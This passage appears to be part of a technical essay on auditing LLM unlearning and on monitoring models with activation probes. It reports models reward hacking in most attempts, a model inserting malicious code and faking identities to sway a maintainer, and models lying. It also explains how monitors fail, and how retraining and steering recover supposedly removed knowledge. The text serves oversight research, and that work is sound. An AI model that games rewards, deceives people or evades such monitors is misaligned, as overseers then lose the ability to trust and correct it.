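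*LACUNA* (Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues, 2026) provides the best argument for finding where a model actually stores the knowledge. The researchers taught models with 1 and 7 billion parameters the personal details of invented people. Training on each group of people updated only that group's randomly chosen 5% of the eligible weights, so the researchers knew where the details were stored. Existing unlearning methods stopped the models from giving the details but mostly missed the right weights, and attacks brought the details back. A simple method applied to the right weights erased the details and resisted the attacks.

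This fits the results for GPT-J. A developer can override a fact by editing weights almost anywhere in the model, but erasing it requires editing the weights that hold it. Still, Boglioni and colleagues needed to know only where those weights were, not how they encode a phone number. No such record of locations exists for an ordinary model, and nothing confines a fact to 5% of its weights.

### Hidden features in a small network

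*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, a survey by Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), distinguishes three outcomes of unlearning. In *behavioural suppression*, the model no longer gives the answer. In *representation-level attenuation*, its internal traces of the answer are also weaker. In *true forgetting*, the model is equivalent to one trained without the data. Shankar and colleagues conclude that no family of methods they reviewed achieves true forgetting.

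Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, show how suppression can work in a network small enough to follow completely. It compresses 16 numbers into four and then reconstructs them. Each number says how strongly some feature is present in the input. The researchers trained the network to stop reporting one feature, B, while it went on reporting the others, and at first they kept the compression step fixed. The output for B is

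output = max(0, s + b)

where s is a score computed from the four compressed numbers and b is a constant called the *bias*.

Suppose s is 0.5 when B is present and 0.2 when it is absent. With a bias of −0.6, the output is 0 in both cases, so B seems to be gone even though s still differs. Raising the bias to −0.3 makes the output 0.2 when B is present and 0 when it is absent.

Samanta and colleagues measured this with the *AUROC*, the probability that a randomly chosen input with B scores higher than one without it. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Across 100 networks, restoring only the old bias raised the average from 0.505 to 0.815. Replacing the output with the absolute value of s + b made it much larger, but the AUROC fell to 0.159 because the network now responded more strongly when B was absent. An auditor who claims to have recovered a fact therefore has to show that the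 model distinguishes it from falsehoods, since a model can produce more output without doing so.

When Samanta and colleagues let the compression step change as well, restoring the bias no longer helped, but the compressed numbers still held some of the information. A linear probe scored only 0.511 on them, which would suggest removal on its own, while a more flexible probe, built from decision trees, scored 0.722. The remaining trace was fragile, because the second probe's score fell to 0.502 when they added a little noise. A probe that finds nothing shows only that a probe of that kind can't read the information. The network is far simpler than a language model, and they do not claim that unlearning in language models works the same way.

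### Retraining on some of the removed facts

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, give a definition of removal that mentions no circuits or layers. Their example is the question of whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. Let Y be the answer, θ the model's weights after training, and U(θ) the weights after unlearning. The information is gone if and only if

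I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where I is the *mutual information*, which measures how much knowing one quantity tells you about another. Imagine that the organisation had been founded in 1949 and the training data had said so. If the mutual information is zero, the weights after unlearning would not be predictably different from what they are now. The definition covers only facts that nobody could work out from other knowledge.

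Nobody can calculate this quantity for a large model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it with an attack:

1. Collect facts that reveal nothing about one another, such as the years of unrelated events.
2. Unlearn all of them.
3. Split them at random into two sets, T and V.
4. Retrain the unlearned model on T.
5. Test it on V.
6. Retrain the original model on T in the same way, and test it on V too.

If the model has only learned to withhold facts of this sort, training it to state the facts in T may break the habit, and the facts in V come back as well. The training cannot have taught the model V, because T contains no information about it. The result is the *recovery rate*:

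recovery rate = (unlearned model's accuracy on V after retraining) / (original model's accuracy on V after retraining)

For example, if the unlearned model reaches 66% and the original reaches 75%, the recovery rate is 0.66 / 0.75 = 88%.

In their main experiments, Deeb and Roger used Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, 628 questions in T and 157 in V. They tested three unlearning methods. *Gradient difference* trains the model to do worse on the facts it should forget and well on other text. *RMU* pushes the model's activations on the unwanted material away from their normal values. The third method trains the model on wrong answers. For facts the model had learned in its original training, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method, as long as unlearning had reduced the model's accuracy on other questions by no more than 5%.

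The questions were multiple-choice with four options, so a model that knew nothing would still get about 25% right. In the example above, that is a recovery rate of 33%, which is the right target instead of zero. Subtracting 25 points from both scores corrects for guessing and gives (66 − 25) / (75 − 25) = 82%, so most of the knowledge would still have come back.

The correction matters more for their result on random birthdays, which they taught the model by fine-tuning and then removed. Recovery rates were below 35% for gradient difference and training on wrong answers, close to what guessing would produce, but RMU's was still high. Recently added facts may be less deeply embedded and easier to remove. Many unlearning benchmarks use invented facts that researchers have just taught the model, so these benchmarks may make unlearning look more thorough than it would be for facts learned in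 the original training.

The test doesn't require knowing the mechanism or where the facts are stored, because it only involves training the model and asking it questions. If the model can state the facts in V again after training, it had still held them, whichever circuit they came through.

Passing the test shows much less than failing it. Deeb and Roger point out that a model could hide each fact in a different place, in which case retraining on T might not recover V. They tried to build a difficult case by teaching a model birthdays using only the first half of its layers, then unlearning some of them using only the second half. Accuracy on the unlearned birthdays was 35% after unlearning and 83% after retraining, so the test detected the hidden knowledge in this case. It might miss knowledge hidden in other ways. The test also doesn't work for skills such as programming, because practice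 on one part of a skill teaches the rest.

### Testing the checks on models with known contents

An auditor has several other checks available, most of which take less compute than retraining. In *Compared to What?*, Kaleem (2026) built models whose contents he knew, to find out which of these checks can be trusted. He invented 156 people and taught two small models, GPT-2 and a Qwen model with 0.6 billion parameters, the birthplaces of 108 of them, choosing from 12 cities. He then aimed to remove the birthplaces of 48 people. For comparison, he made models that had never learned those 48 facts, and models in which he knew the facts were only hidden. In the hidden-fact models, he froze the lower layers during unlearning, which preserved whatever those layers encoded.

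Questioning the models barely distinguished hidden facts from absent ones. On Qwen, the AUROC was 0.52 to 0.55 for the original questions and 0.51 to 0.53 for paraphrases, where 0.5 is chance. An auditor who only asked questions would have passed the models with hidden facts.

Kaleem then tried checks that use more than the model's answers. He trained linear probes to predict the city from the activations, and scored each probe only on people it hadn't been trained on. He also used the *logit lens*, which applies the model's final step to the activations of an earlier layer to show what the model would predict if it stopped there. To test relearning, he retrained on half of the people and measured the improvement on the other half. He also recorded the probability that each model gave to the correct city. The table shows how well each check distinguishes a Qwen model from one that never learned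 the facts, with a score near 0.5 meaning that the check can't tell them apart.

| Check | Facts known to be hidden | After NPO | After RMU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, last layer | 0.83–0.88 | 0.57–0.62 | 0.50 |
| Logit lens, middle layers | 0.88–0.99 | 0.32–0.42 | 0.76 |
| Relearning | 0.65–0.80 | 0.58–0.61 | 0.82 |
| Probability of the correct city | 0.10–0.17 | 0.10–0.17 | 0.10–0.17 |

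NPO is an unlearning method that trains the model to disprefer the correct answers, and Kaleem had to accept more general damage to the Qwen model than he had planned before it worked. (The relearning range for hidden facts includes GPT-2.)

All four checks can detect facts hidden in frozen layers, but they give conflicting results for RMU, a real unlearning method. The probe detects no trace of the facts, whereas retraining brings them back faster than it improves even the model that never underwent unlearning. The evidence that NPO leaves the facts in place is weaker. Its score of 0.58 to 0.61 is not far from chance, given 48 people and a single never-taught model for comparison, although its average improvement was 70–84% of that of the model with its facts intact.

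Deeb and Roger had anticipated the disagreement over RMU. A probe reads activations, and a model's weights can hold information that does not appear in its activations on a given prompt. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) uses a more elaborate internal reading to estimate whether a model recognises the answer to a question, but the same limit applies. On questions where a model had been trained to conceal its knowledge, the reading was 0.85, compared with 0.30 for things it did not know. After RMU was used to remove knowledge from a Gemma model, the reading fell from 0.85 to 0.39, close to the 0.35 for unknown items. The reading is effective for catching a model that withholds an answer it knows. But since RMU models can relearn, a low reading doesn't show that the knowledge has left the weights.

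Li and colleagues used the logit lens to argue that their edits removed chemistry knowledge rather than suppressing it. After they changed layer 9, the average probability of the correct English answer in the intermediate layers fell from 29% to 1.5%. Kaleem's results for NPO show that a low logit-lens reading isn't enough to establish removal. After NPO, the logit lens put the correct city below its level in a model that had never learned it, yet the unlearned model still relearned it. Li and colleagues' own results contain a similar warning sign, since their unlearned model got at most 2% of the English chemistry questions right, compared with 12% before they taught it the questions.

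A model that never learned where someone was born can't single out the true city and lower its probability. So if an unlearned model gives that city less probability than a never-taught model does, it may still hold information about the birthplace. On average, the RMU model gave the correct city about 3,000 times less probability than the never-taught model did, and the gap was far larger for NPO. Some of this was general damage, since NPO also lowered the probabilities for people whom no model had learned about. But for every unlearned model, the drop was significantly larger for the people it was trained to forget.

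Under Deeb and Roger's definition, suppressing a fact too strongly can count as failing to remove it. If unlearning suppresses the true city more than the other eleven, anyone who knows this can still recover the answer from the weights by looking for the city the model is least likely to name.

### Choosing a strong attack

The result of a retraining test depends on what the auditor retrains on. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, removed the names of invented authors from a Llama 2 model and tried two kinds of retraining data: other facts about the same authors, such as where they were born, and questions that asked for the full names of different authors in the same form as the forgotten questions. With one unlearning method, the facts about the same authors brought back no names even after long retraining, so an auditor who used only those facts would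 have reported a pass. The questions in the same form brought the names back after a few steps.

They also found that recovery can rise and then fall as retraining continues, so the auditor should test at every step and report the highest value. On an older benchmark about Harry Potter, retraining on meaningless filler text restored about as much forgotten material as retraining on passages about the subject, when every dataset was given the same number of training steps.

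Yoon and colleagues suggest paraphrasing the unwanted facts in many sentence forms before unlearning, which made the names much harder to recover. More of the information may be gone, or this attack may just no longer recover it. A test becomes weaker evidence when a developer tunes an unlearning method against it, so an auditor should withhold at least one attack from developers.

Steering can also revive facts without retraining. In *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026) taught models facts about invented authors, then made them unlearn the facts about some of them. Unlearning mostly changed the later layers. To capture this change as a vector, the researchers made a second model unlearn a different set of authors and took the difference between its activations and those of the model before unlearning. Subtracting this vector from the first model's activations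 restored about 50% of the lost knowledge in a Qwen model and 90% in a Gemma model. Because the vector came from different authors, it cannot have contained the missing facts. However, the researchers chose its strength using questions about the forgotten facts, so these figures show what a well-informed attacker could achieve.

A steering vector that recovers the knowledge is enough to refute a claim of removal, even if other vectors also work. If one vector fails, another might still succeed.

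### Training models so that they can forget

Since removal after training is unreliable, developers could instead control what knowledge enters the model, or where in the model it is stored. The simplest approach is to filter the unwanted material out of the training data. This is the standard that other methods have to meet, because models that were never taught the facts, like Kaleem's, have none hidden to recover. But filtering has to happen before training, and someone has to decide what to filter.

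That decision is difficult. In *What to Forget in Unlearning?*, Jha, Allouah and colleagues (2026) considered requests to stop a model from reproducing a song or a book. Quotations and near-copies of the text may also appear throughout the training data. Selecting passages by matching words often suppressed the text only weakly. A selection method designed with the test in mind suppressed it almost completely, but also damaged the model's memory of works that nobody had asked it to forget. Their experiments concern unlearning, but a data filter that misses the quotations would also leave some of the text in the training data.

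Another approach lets the model learn the material but keeps it in one place. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (2026) describes models that store knowledge of a topic in a part called a *sink*, which a developer can switch off. With the sink for Harry Potter switched off, the model predicted the text of the books exactly as well as a model trained without them. Given the opening words of the first book, it continued with fluent prose unrelated to wizards.

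A match with a model trained without the books is better evidence of removal than a wrong answer, because it also rules out excessive suppression. But it only tests outputs, and some knowledge of the story could have leaked into the weights that all topics share. Retraining on a few chapters would be one way to check. Unlike with an ordinary model, the developer chose in advance where the knowledge would be stored, so no one needs to identify the mechanism afterwards.

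A developer can also use *distillation*, training a new model to imitate the outputs of an unlearned one. The new model doesn't start from the old weights, so it shouldn't pick up facts that leave no trace in the old model's outputs. It can still pick up facts that do leave a trace. For example, if the old model gives the true answer an unusually low probability, the new one may learn to avoid that answer too. The distilled model therefore needs the same tests as any other.

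### An order of checks for an auditor

It makes sense to run the easiest checks first, because if any of them shows that the model still has the knowledge, the rest are unnecessary.

1. **Define what should be gone.** List the facts and choose some that nobody could infer from the others. Decide whether the claim covers only the model or the whole product. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a product may also keep the information in a search index, a cache or a memory file, which no test of the weights will reveal.
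2. **Set the baselines.** Find out how a model without the knowledge would score, if possible from one trained without the data and otherwise from questions about invented people. The auditor also needs the original model, since the recovery rate compares the two.
3. **Ask questions.** Use paraphrases, multiple-choice versions and other languages. A correct answer well above the guessing rate refutes removal. If there are none, the auditor can say that the model does not give the information when asked in these ways.
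4. **Look at the probabilities.** If the model gives true answers much less probability than an ignorant model would, it has probably suppressed them. A normal probability rules out this particular sign of suppression and nothing more.
5. **Read the activations.** Use the logit lens and both linear and more flexible probes, after checking that they detect facts in a model known to be hiding them. If a probe can read the answers for facts it was not trained on, the knowledge is still there. If it can't, the auditor can say only that these tools found no trace on these prompts.
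6. **Steer.** Build a vector from other unlearned facts, and test on false statements as well as true ones. If the true answers return, they were suppressed.
7. **Retrain.** Use facts in the same sentence form as the ones held back, try several learning rates and report the best result. A recovery rate clearly above the guessing level refutes removal. A rate at that level supports the claim that the information withstands this attack, with this much data and training.

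The number of questions in a test limits how small an amount of remaining knowledge it can detect. Deeb and Roger tested 157 questions in each of two runs, which gives a margin of error of up to 5.5 percentage points. An auditor using a test of that size could not distinguish a model that retains none of the facts from one that retains one in 50.

Some uses require only part of the list. Shankar and colleagues consider behavioural suppression adequate for copyrighted text, where the harm is the model reproducing it, but not for hazardous knowledge. Deeb and Roger likewise accept that safety may only require making information hard enough to reach. A company that keeps its model on its own servers and does not let customers fine-tune it could reasonably rely on strong results from questioning the model. Once the company publishes the weights, anyone can retrain them, so it should require at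 least a pass at step 7.

Passing every step shows only that the model withstood the listed attacks. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* uses "certificate" only for a proof whose assumptions cover the model, the data and the range of uses in question. Without such a proof, an auditor should report the attacks, the effort spent on them and the highest recovery rate, and should not claim that the knowledge is gone.

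## Detecting misbehaviour with probes on a model's activations

An operator who wants to know whether a model is lying or cheating has to judge every session, often while it is still running, whereas an auditor can spend weeks checking whether a model still holds a piece of knowledge. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, defines *monitorability* as the degree to which people can tell what an AI system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. The primer adds that many monitoring techniques are new and that researchers do not understand their limits well.

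Many operators have a second language model read an agent's actions and written reasoning. This kind of monitoring may be getting harder. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make agents monitorable are weakening in the new models AISI tests, some faster than AISI expected. One worry is that models can do more without writing out the steps. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

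A probe can read a model's activations whether or not the model writes down its reasoning, and this takes almost no extra computation because the model produces the activations anyway. Such a probe relies only on an association between high scores and misbehaviour, which is the lowest rung of Pearl's ladder of causation. An operator can test this association on labelled examples without explaining how the model works.

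### Building a detector

The procedure has four steps:

1. Collect examples of the misbehaviour and of ordinary work, and label them.
2. Record the activations and train a probe to separate the two groups. If there are no examples of the misbehaviour, fit the normal range of the activations instead.
3. Choose a threshold that ordinary sessions rarely exceed.
4. Test the detector on kinds of case that the training examples did not include.

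Labelling examples of cheating is difficult. A coding model may try to rewrite the tests that grade its work, but fail because the file is locked. *hacktrace* (2026), a study of monitors for this sort of cheating, distinguishes attempted shortcuts from successful exploits. If only successful exploits count as cheating, the failed attempt is labelled honest, even though the model's activations may have been much the same as in a successful one. An operator who wants to stop cheating early should therefore count attempts as cheating. Some researchers instead label each session by whether it came from a model trained to cheat or from a normal one. This takes less work, but the probe may learn to recognise the model rather than the cheating.

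A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight learned from the examples and adds up the results to give a score. The alternative in step 2 needs only ordinary sessions. The operator calculates the average activations μ and the covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each activation varies and which ones rise and fall together. The distance d of new activations h from the normal range is given by

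d² = (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)

Suppose two activations each have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.9. In the readings (1.5, 1.5) and (1.5, −1.5), every value is 1.5 standard deviations from its average. But the first reading has a Mahalanobis distance of 1.5 and the second has a distance of 6.7, because the two activations usually rise and fall together. A threshold of 3.0 would flag only the second reading. If the activations follow a normal distribution, only 1% of ordinary readings would exceed that threshold.

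This is harder in a real model. With 4,096 activations per token, Σ has about 8.4 million distinct entries, so the operator needs a lot of data or has to reduce the activations to a few directions first. The method also flags anything unusual, such as a request in a rare language, and misses any misbehaviour that was common in the sessions used to define the normal range.

The operator can set the threshold by running the detector on, say, 10,000 ordinary sessions and choosing the score that only 100 of them exceed, which gives a false-alarm rate of 1%. This rate has to apply to whole sessions, because if a probe scored each token separately, with an independent 1% chance of a false alarm on each, almost every session of 1,000 tokens would trigger it.

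*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) gives an example of the whole procedure, using a probe that monitors models during training. The probe was trained on datasets from outside the environment in which it would be used, and its threshold flagged 5% of the honest examples in a validation set. Because that validation set came from the same datasets, the false-alarm rate in the new environment could be higher or lower than 5%.

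### False alarms when misbehaviour is rare

When misbehaviour is rare, most of a detector's alerts can be false even if its false-alarm rate is only 1%. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1,000 out of a million sessions. A detector that catches 90% of the bad sessions raises 900 true alerts. It also raises false alerts in 1% of the other 999,000 sessions, which is 9,990. Only about 8% of the 10,890 alerts are real.

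In general, if a fraction p of sessions are bad, the detector catches a fraction r of them, and the false-alarm rate is f, then

share of alerts that are real = rp / (rp + f(1 − p))

| False-alarm rate | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 900 | 49,950 | 2% |
| 1% | 900 | 9,990 | 8% |
| 0.1% | 900 | 999 | 47% |
| 0.01% | 900 | 100 | 90% |

Catching more of the bad sessions barely helps, because at a false-alarm rate of 1%, only 9% of alerts would be real even if the detector caught all 1,000. Reducing false alarms helps far more, but a very low rate is hard to verify. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.01%, an operator would need about 30,000 honest sessions without one false alarm. Honest sessions are hard to collect from real traffic, since 30,000 sessions from this model would include about 30 bad ones. If the operator treated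 them all as honest and set the threshold so that only three sessions scored above it, the detector would miss at least 90% of the bad sessions.

The tolerable number of false alarms depends on what happens after an alert. UK AISI's primer mentions both automated safeguards and human review. If each human review takes five minutes, reviewing 10,890 alerts takes about 900 hours. An alert that only pauses a session for a few seconds while another program checks it is much less of a burden.

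### Passing alerts to slower monitors

A monitor as capable as the model it watches could double the cost of running that model, according to *AI Safety at the Frontier: Paper Highlights of January 2026*, a round-up of research. Developers therefore use probes as a first filter. The round-up describes systems from Anthropic and Google DeepMind in which a probe screens everything and a language model examines what the probe flags. Combining the two reduced both costs and errors.

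Suppose a second, expensive monitor reads the 10,890 alerts from the earlier example. It confirms 90% of the real ones and wrongly confirms 5% of the false ones. That leaves 810 real alerts and about 500 false ones, so 62% are real, and the second monitor has read only about 1% of the sessions. This assumes that the second monitor is no more likely to wrongly flag an honest session that the probe flagged than any other honest session. If it wrongly confirmed half of the probe's false alarms, only 14% of the remaining alerts would be real.

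Those two systems monitor for misuse, such as a user asking for help with a weapon. Detectors for misuse are easier to build than detectors for deception because operators can write as many harmful requests as they need for training. Examples of a model deceiving its operator unprompted are much harder to collect.

OpenAI also uses probes to monitor its own agents. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes an internal system with activation probes as the bottom layer, followed by a model that reviews the agent's work, an investigative agent, a further automated investigation and a human response. OpenAI tests the system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, and audits its current internal traffic. The audits matter because otherwise nobody reviews sessions that raise no alert, but they are slow to find anything when misbehaviour is rare. In the example of a million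 sessions, the detector missed 100 bad ones, so a random sample of 10,000 unflagged sessions would contain about one of them.

A model can also help detect misuse by assessing its own conversations. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026), the model answers a short question about the safety of the conversation after each response. On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, this flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier rated potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. If it caught 78% of all bad sessions, about 7% of alerts in the example above would be real, nearly the same as for the probe. But the 78% measures agreement with another classifier, so it doesn't count misuse that both missed.

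Even so, Zhang and colleagues found large-scale misuse that other methods had not identified. A weak detector can find such misuse if the operator looks at many sessions together. A user with 100 harmless sessions should trigger about one false alarm, and the chance of ten or more is below one in ten million if the alarms are independent. The alarms may not be independent, since a security researcher could trigger the same one every day. Self-assessment also relies on the model to report honestly, so it is better suited to detecting misuse by users than misbehaviour by the model.

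Lindsey says it has become more urgent at Anthropic to improve, test and deploy monitors that read activations, because of concern that models' outputs and written reasoning will reveal less. His team has shifted its focus from explaining models completely towards research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

### Probes for reward hacking

A model is *reward hacking* when it gets a high score without doing what the score is supposed to measure, for instance by copying the answers to a test. *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, tested three open models, Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max, on three benchmarks of long, multi-step tasks. It reports reward hacking in 50% to 96% of attempts, depending on the model and benchmark. Its description of reward hacking includes recognising that the task is a test and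 reasoning about hidden checks, as well as copying memorised solutions, so a stricter definition might give lower rates.

The researchers found an internal signal by taking the difference between average activations on short, artificial examples of code, as in the standard method for building a steering vector. They then looked for the passages of internet text that activated this direction most strongly. One was about manufacturers who design computers to do well in speed tests without being fast otherwise. Another was about a program that was supposed to turn aerial photographs into street maps and back, but cheated by hiding information in a faint signal.

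These passages suggest that the direction represents the general idea of gaming a measure rather than a quirk of the code examples. But the people who wrote the passages were not cheating, so the direction evidently also responds to cheating as a topic. A probe based on it might therefore raise a false alarm when a user asks for an essay about exam fraud. An operator should include such sessions among the honest examples.

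Goodfire also built probes to detect reward hacking, and reports that they work well beyond their training data and catch cases that monitors of written reasoning miss. The second finding is a good reason to use both kinds of monitor. But even random alarms on 10% of sessions would catch about 10% of the cases that another monitor missed. To measure how much a probe adds, a developer should therefore compare using both monitors with making the existing one sensitive enough to raise the same total number of false alarms.

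The high rate of reward hacking also makes alerts look more reliable than they would be where misbehaviour is rarer. If a detector catches 90% of bad cases and wrongly flags 1% of innocent ones, 99% of its alerts are correct when half of all attempts are bad, but only 8% are correct when one session in 1,000 is bad. Goodfire mentions that Anthropic's investigation of recent security incidents covered 481 million transcripts. If nearly all of them were innocent, a 1% false-alarm rate would produce about 4.8 million false alerts.

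Training is therefore a good place to use these probes. Goodfire suggests pausing runs when a probe detects a hack, and using probes to find faulty or impossible tasks that encourage cheating. A high alert rate can reveal a bad task even if some individual alerts are wrong. With the same detector, about 1% of attempts would trigger alerts on a task where the model never cheats, compared with about 46% on a task where it cheats in half its attempts.

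According to Goodfire, models "know" when they are reward hacking, which is a stronger claim than detection requires. The probe works if the signal accompanies reward hacking, even if the signal doesn't amount to knowledge or help cause the behaviour.

### Deception probes on unfamiliar cases

A deception probe is useful only if it works on lies unlike those in its training data. *Rift* (2026) tested this with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, using honest answers and lies about 12 facts each in geography, science and history. A linear probe trained on the model's activations for one subject perfectly separated lies from honest answers in the other two.

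The result is encouraging, but the test was small. If there was one lie per fact, a probe that misses one lie in five would still catch all 12 lies in a subject about 7% of the time. Perfect separation also shows only that some threshold would have worked on the test answers. An operator would have to choose the threshold in advance, and the result doesn't show that one chosen on geography would have worked on history.

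*Rift* identifies a more serious problem, which is that all the lies followed the same template, so the probe may have learned to recognise the template instead of the deception. As a stricter check, the paper suggests training the probe on one format of deception and testing it on another.

A small example shows what could go wrong. Suppose one activation, h₁, is 1 when the model is lying, and another, h₂, is 1 when the prompt includes a request to lie. In the training data, the model lies exactly when someone asks it to.

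| Case | h₁ | h₂ | Probe on h₁ | Probe on h₂ | Probe on the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest answer (training) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lie on request (training) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Lie that nobody asked for | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Honest answer despite a request to lie | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

All three probes classify the training cases perfectly, and would do the same on any number of new subjects as long as the lies were still told on request. They disagree on the last two rows. The usual training method favours the third probe, which is the average, because it penalises the sum of the squared weights. That sum is 0.5 for the third probe and 1 for each of the others. The third probe gives an unprompted lie the same score as an honest answer, so no threshold can separate them.

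### What knowledge of the mechanism adds

The researcher in this example doesn't need to know how the model lies. A few labelled cases from the last two rows would show which probe to use. A signal that correlates with the misbehaviour is enough, as long as new cases resemble those on which an operator has tested the detector. The signal doesn't even need to have a causal role. If a model kept a trace of having lied that affected none of its later outputs, patching the trace would show no effect, but a probe on it would still detect lies very well.

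Choosing between the probes is harder when nobody can collect the new cases. A developer may worry that a model deceives people only when it expects to get away with it, but have no confirmed example. Intervening on the model can help. If changing h₁ makes the model's answers false and changing h₂ does not, the probe on h₁ is the better choice, because it depends on something that produces lies rather than on how the researcher obtained them. This is an effect claim, so an intervention-sufficient explanation is enough.

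Knowing the mechanism can also suggest new cases to test, as with CLIP and the labelled apple. Someone who knows that a deception probe relies partly on the wording of the request could test the probe without the request.

But even if we know how the model produced the lies in the examples, it may produce other lies by a different route, which might leave h₁ at 0. To promise that the probe will catch unfamiliar lies, a developer would have to establish that all deception passes through h₁. This exclusion claim requires ruling out every route that bypasses h₁, but it doesn't require finding a unique explanation. No published test of a deception probe comes close to establishing such a claim.

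There is also little evidence so far that more interpretable detectors work better on unfamiliar data. Google DeepMind's probes built on sparse autoencoders, for example, mostly did not. And a probe is not always better than watching what a model does. *Rogue AI Agents: Is Surface-Level Monitoring Enough?*, a post by an interpretability researcher, discusses an AISI test in which a model tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and created fake identities to influence a maintainer. Standard security monitoring caught this behaviour. The post still argues for stronger controls while a model is running, but a developer who proposes an internal monitor should show that it catches something simpler checks miss.

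Detectors can also lose accuracy when a model is optimised against them. A good result therefore applies to the model the operator tested, and the operator should repeat the tests after further training.

Between tests, the operator can look for signs that new cases no longer resemble the old ones by fitting the normal range of the activations, even alongside a trained probe. In the lying example, h₁ and h₂ always match in the training data, so an unprompted lie would be far outside the normal range, although the probe on the average gives it only a middling score. An honest answer despite a request to lie would also be far outside the range. The operator can't tell from the distance which of the two has happened, but it is a reason to distrust the probe's score and send the session to a slower monitor. (Checking whether an output arose in the usual way requires comparing mechanisms.) This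 safeguard fails if the new kind of misbehaviour leaves the recorded activations within their usual range, and the operator may then have only the model's actions as evidence.

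## Detecting outputs produced for an unusual reason

*Mechanistic anomaly detection* aims to flag outputs that a model produced for a different reason than usual. This is a narrower target than unusual activations. A monitor that measures how far activations are from their normal range may flag a harmless request in a rare language, even if the model handles it in the ordinary way.

Paul Christiano proposed the idea in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022), published by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of AI alignment. ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of finding out what a model knows when its outputs don't reveal it.

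### The diamond and the cameras

Suppose someone keeps a diamond in a vault and films it with several cameras. An AI model predicts very accurately what the cameras will show over the next hour. The owner wants to know whether the diamond will be safe, but the model predicts only images. If a thief is going to take the diamond and replace the camera footage with an old recording, the model will correctly predict footage of a diamond.

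Christiano's proposal has four steps:

1. Collect trusted cases, in which the cameras show a diamond because it is there.
2. Find an explanation, π, of how the model comes to predict a diamond in these cases.
3. When the model predicts a diamond in a new case, check whether π accounts for that prediction too.
4. If it doesn't, raise an alarm.

For example, the model might represent the diamond as a stable arrangement of atoms and predict the light it will reflect. If a thief replaces the diamond with an identical-looking fake between two frames of video, the predicted images stay the same, but now because the thief copied the diamond's appearance, which is a reason π does not cover.

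Let f(x) be a number that measures how strongly the model predicts a diamond on input x, and let E[f] be its average over the trusted cases. For a new input x*, the detector should estimate how much of the difference f(x*) − E[f] comes from the same causes that make f vary among the trusted cases. This detector checks whether the model processed x* in an unusual way, which can happen even when x* looks normal, whereas an ordinary outlier detector checks whether x* itself looks unusual.

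### Explanations that agree on every trusted case

Step 2 assumes that there is one explanation to find. Suppose that on every trusted night the diamond is in the vault, the camera feed contains a picture of a diamond, and nobody has broken in. If the model represents all three facts, there are at least three explanations of its prediction:

- **Object:** it predicts a diamond because it represents the diamond as being in the vault.
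- **Feed:** it predicts a diamond because it represents the feed as containing a picture of one.
- **Quiet:** it predicts a diamond because it represents the vault as undisturbed.

More trusted data will not help to choose between them. All three facts are true on every trusted night, so swapping the model's internal values between trusted nights replaces "true" with "true" and has no effect. The toy network had the same problem, because its two units always matched on ordinary inputs.

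Setting the internal values by hand might rule out some explanations but could still leave more than one. The model may first work out that the diamond is there, then that the feed will show it, and then make its prediction. Changing either value would change the prediction, so "object" and "feed" would each correctly describe a different stage of one computation. The two explanations would still differ in the case of a thief who replays a recording. Christiano acknowledges that, with only one sensor, defining "the diamond is safe" as the normal reason for the sensor's reading cannot distinguish one part of the causal path from another.

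The owner therefore needs a rule for combining the explanations into a single alarm. The table compares three rules on an ordinary night and on two new kinds of night.

| | Ordinary night | Guard stops a thief in the vault | Thief replays a recording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | covers it | covers it | does not |
| Feed | covers it | covers it | covers it |
| Quiet | covers it | does not | does not |
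| **Alarm if any explanation fails** | no alarm | false alarm | alarm |
| **Alarm if most explanations fail** | no alarm | no alarm | alarm |
| **Alarm only if all explanations fail** | no alarm | no alarm | missed theft |

The first rule is the most cautious. It catches the theft as long as one explanation in the set fails to cover it, and nobody has to know which explanation is right. Its drawback is false alarms. If each explanation wrongly rejects 1% of harmless cases and the errors are independent, a set of 100 explanations will reject 63% of harmless cases. The errors of real explanations would overlap, so the true figure would be between 1% and 63%.

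The last rule has the opposite effect, because it accepts a case if any good explanation covers it. If each explanation independently covers 10% of thefts by mistake, a detector with ten explanations will raise the alarm on only 35% of thefts, those that none of the ten covers. With 100 explanations, almost every theft would go undetected. A developer could instead use the first good explanation found and ignore the rest. This takes little work, but the result depends on luck, since a detector built on "feed" alone would miss every replayed recording.

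Taking a majority vote, or averaging how well the explanations cover a case, seems the best compromise in the table, but the result depends on which explanations the search returns. Circuit searches often find many near-copies of the same circuit. If the owner had ten versions of "feed" and one each of the others, only 2 of the 12 explanations would fail on the replayed recording, and the vote would miss the theft. Grouping explanations that always give the same verdict would reduce this problem, but someone would still have to decide how to weight each group.

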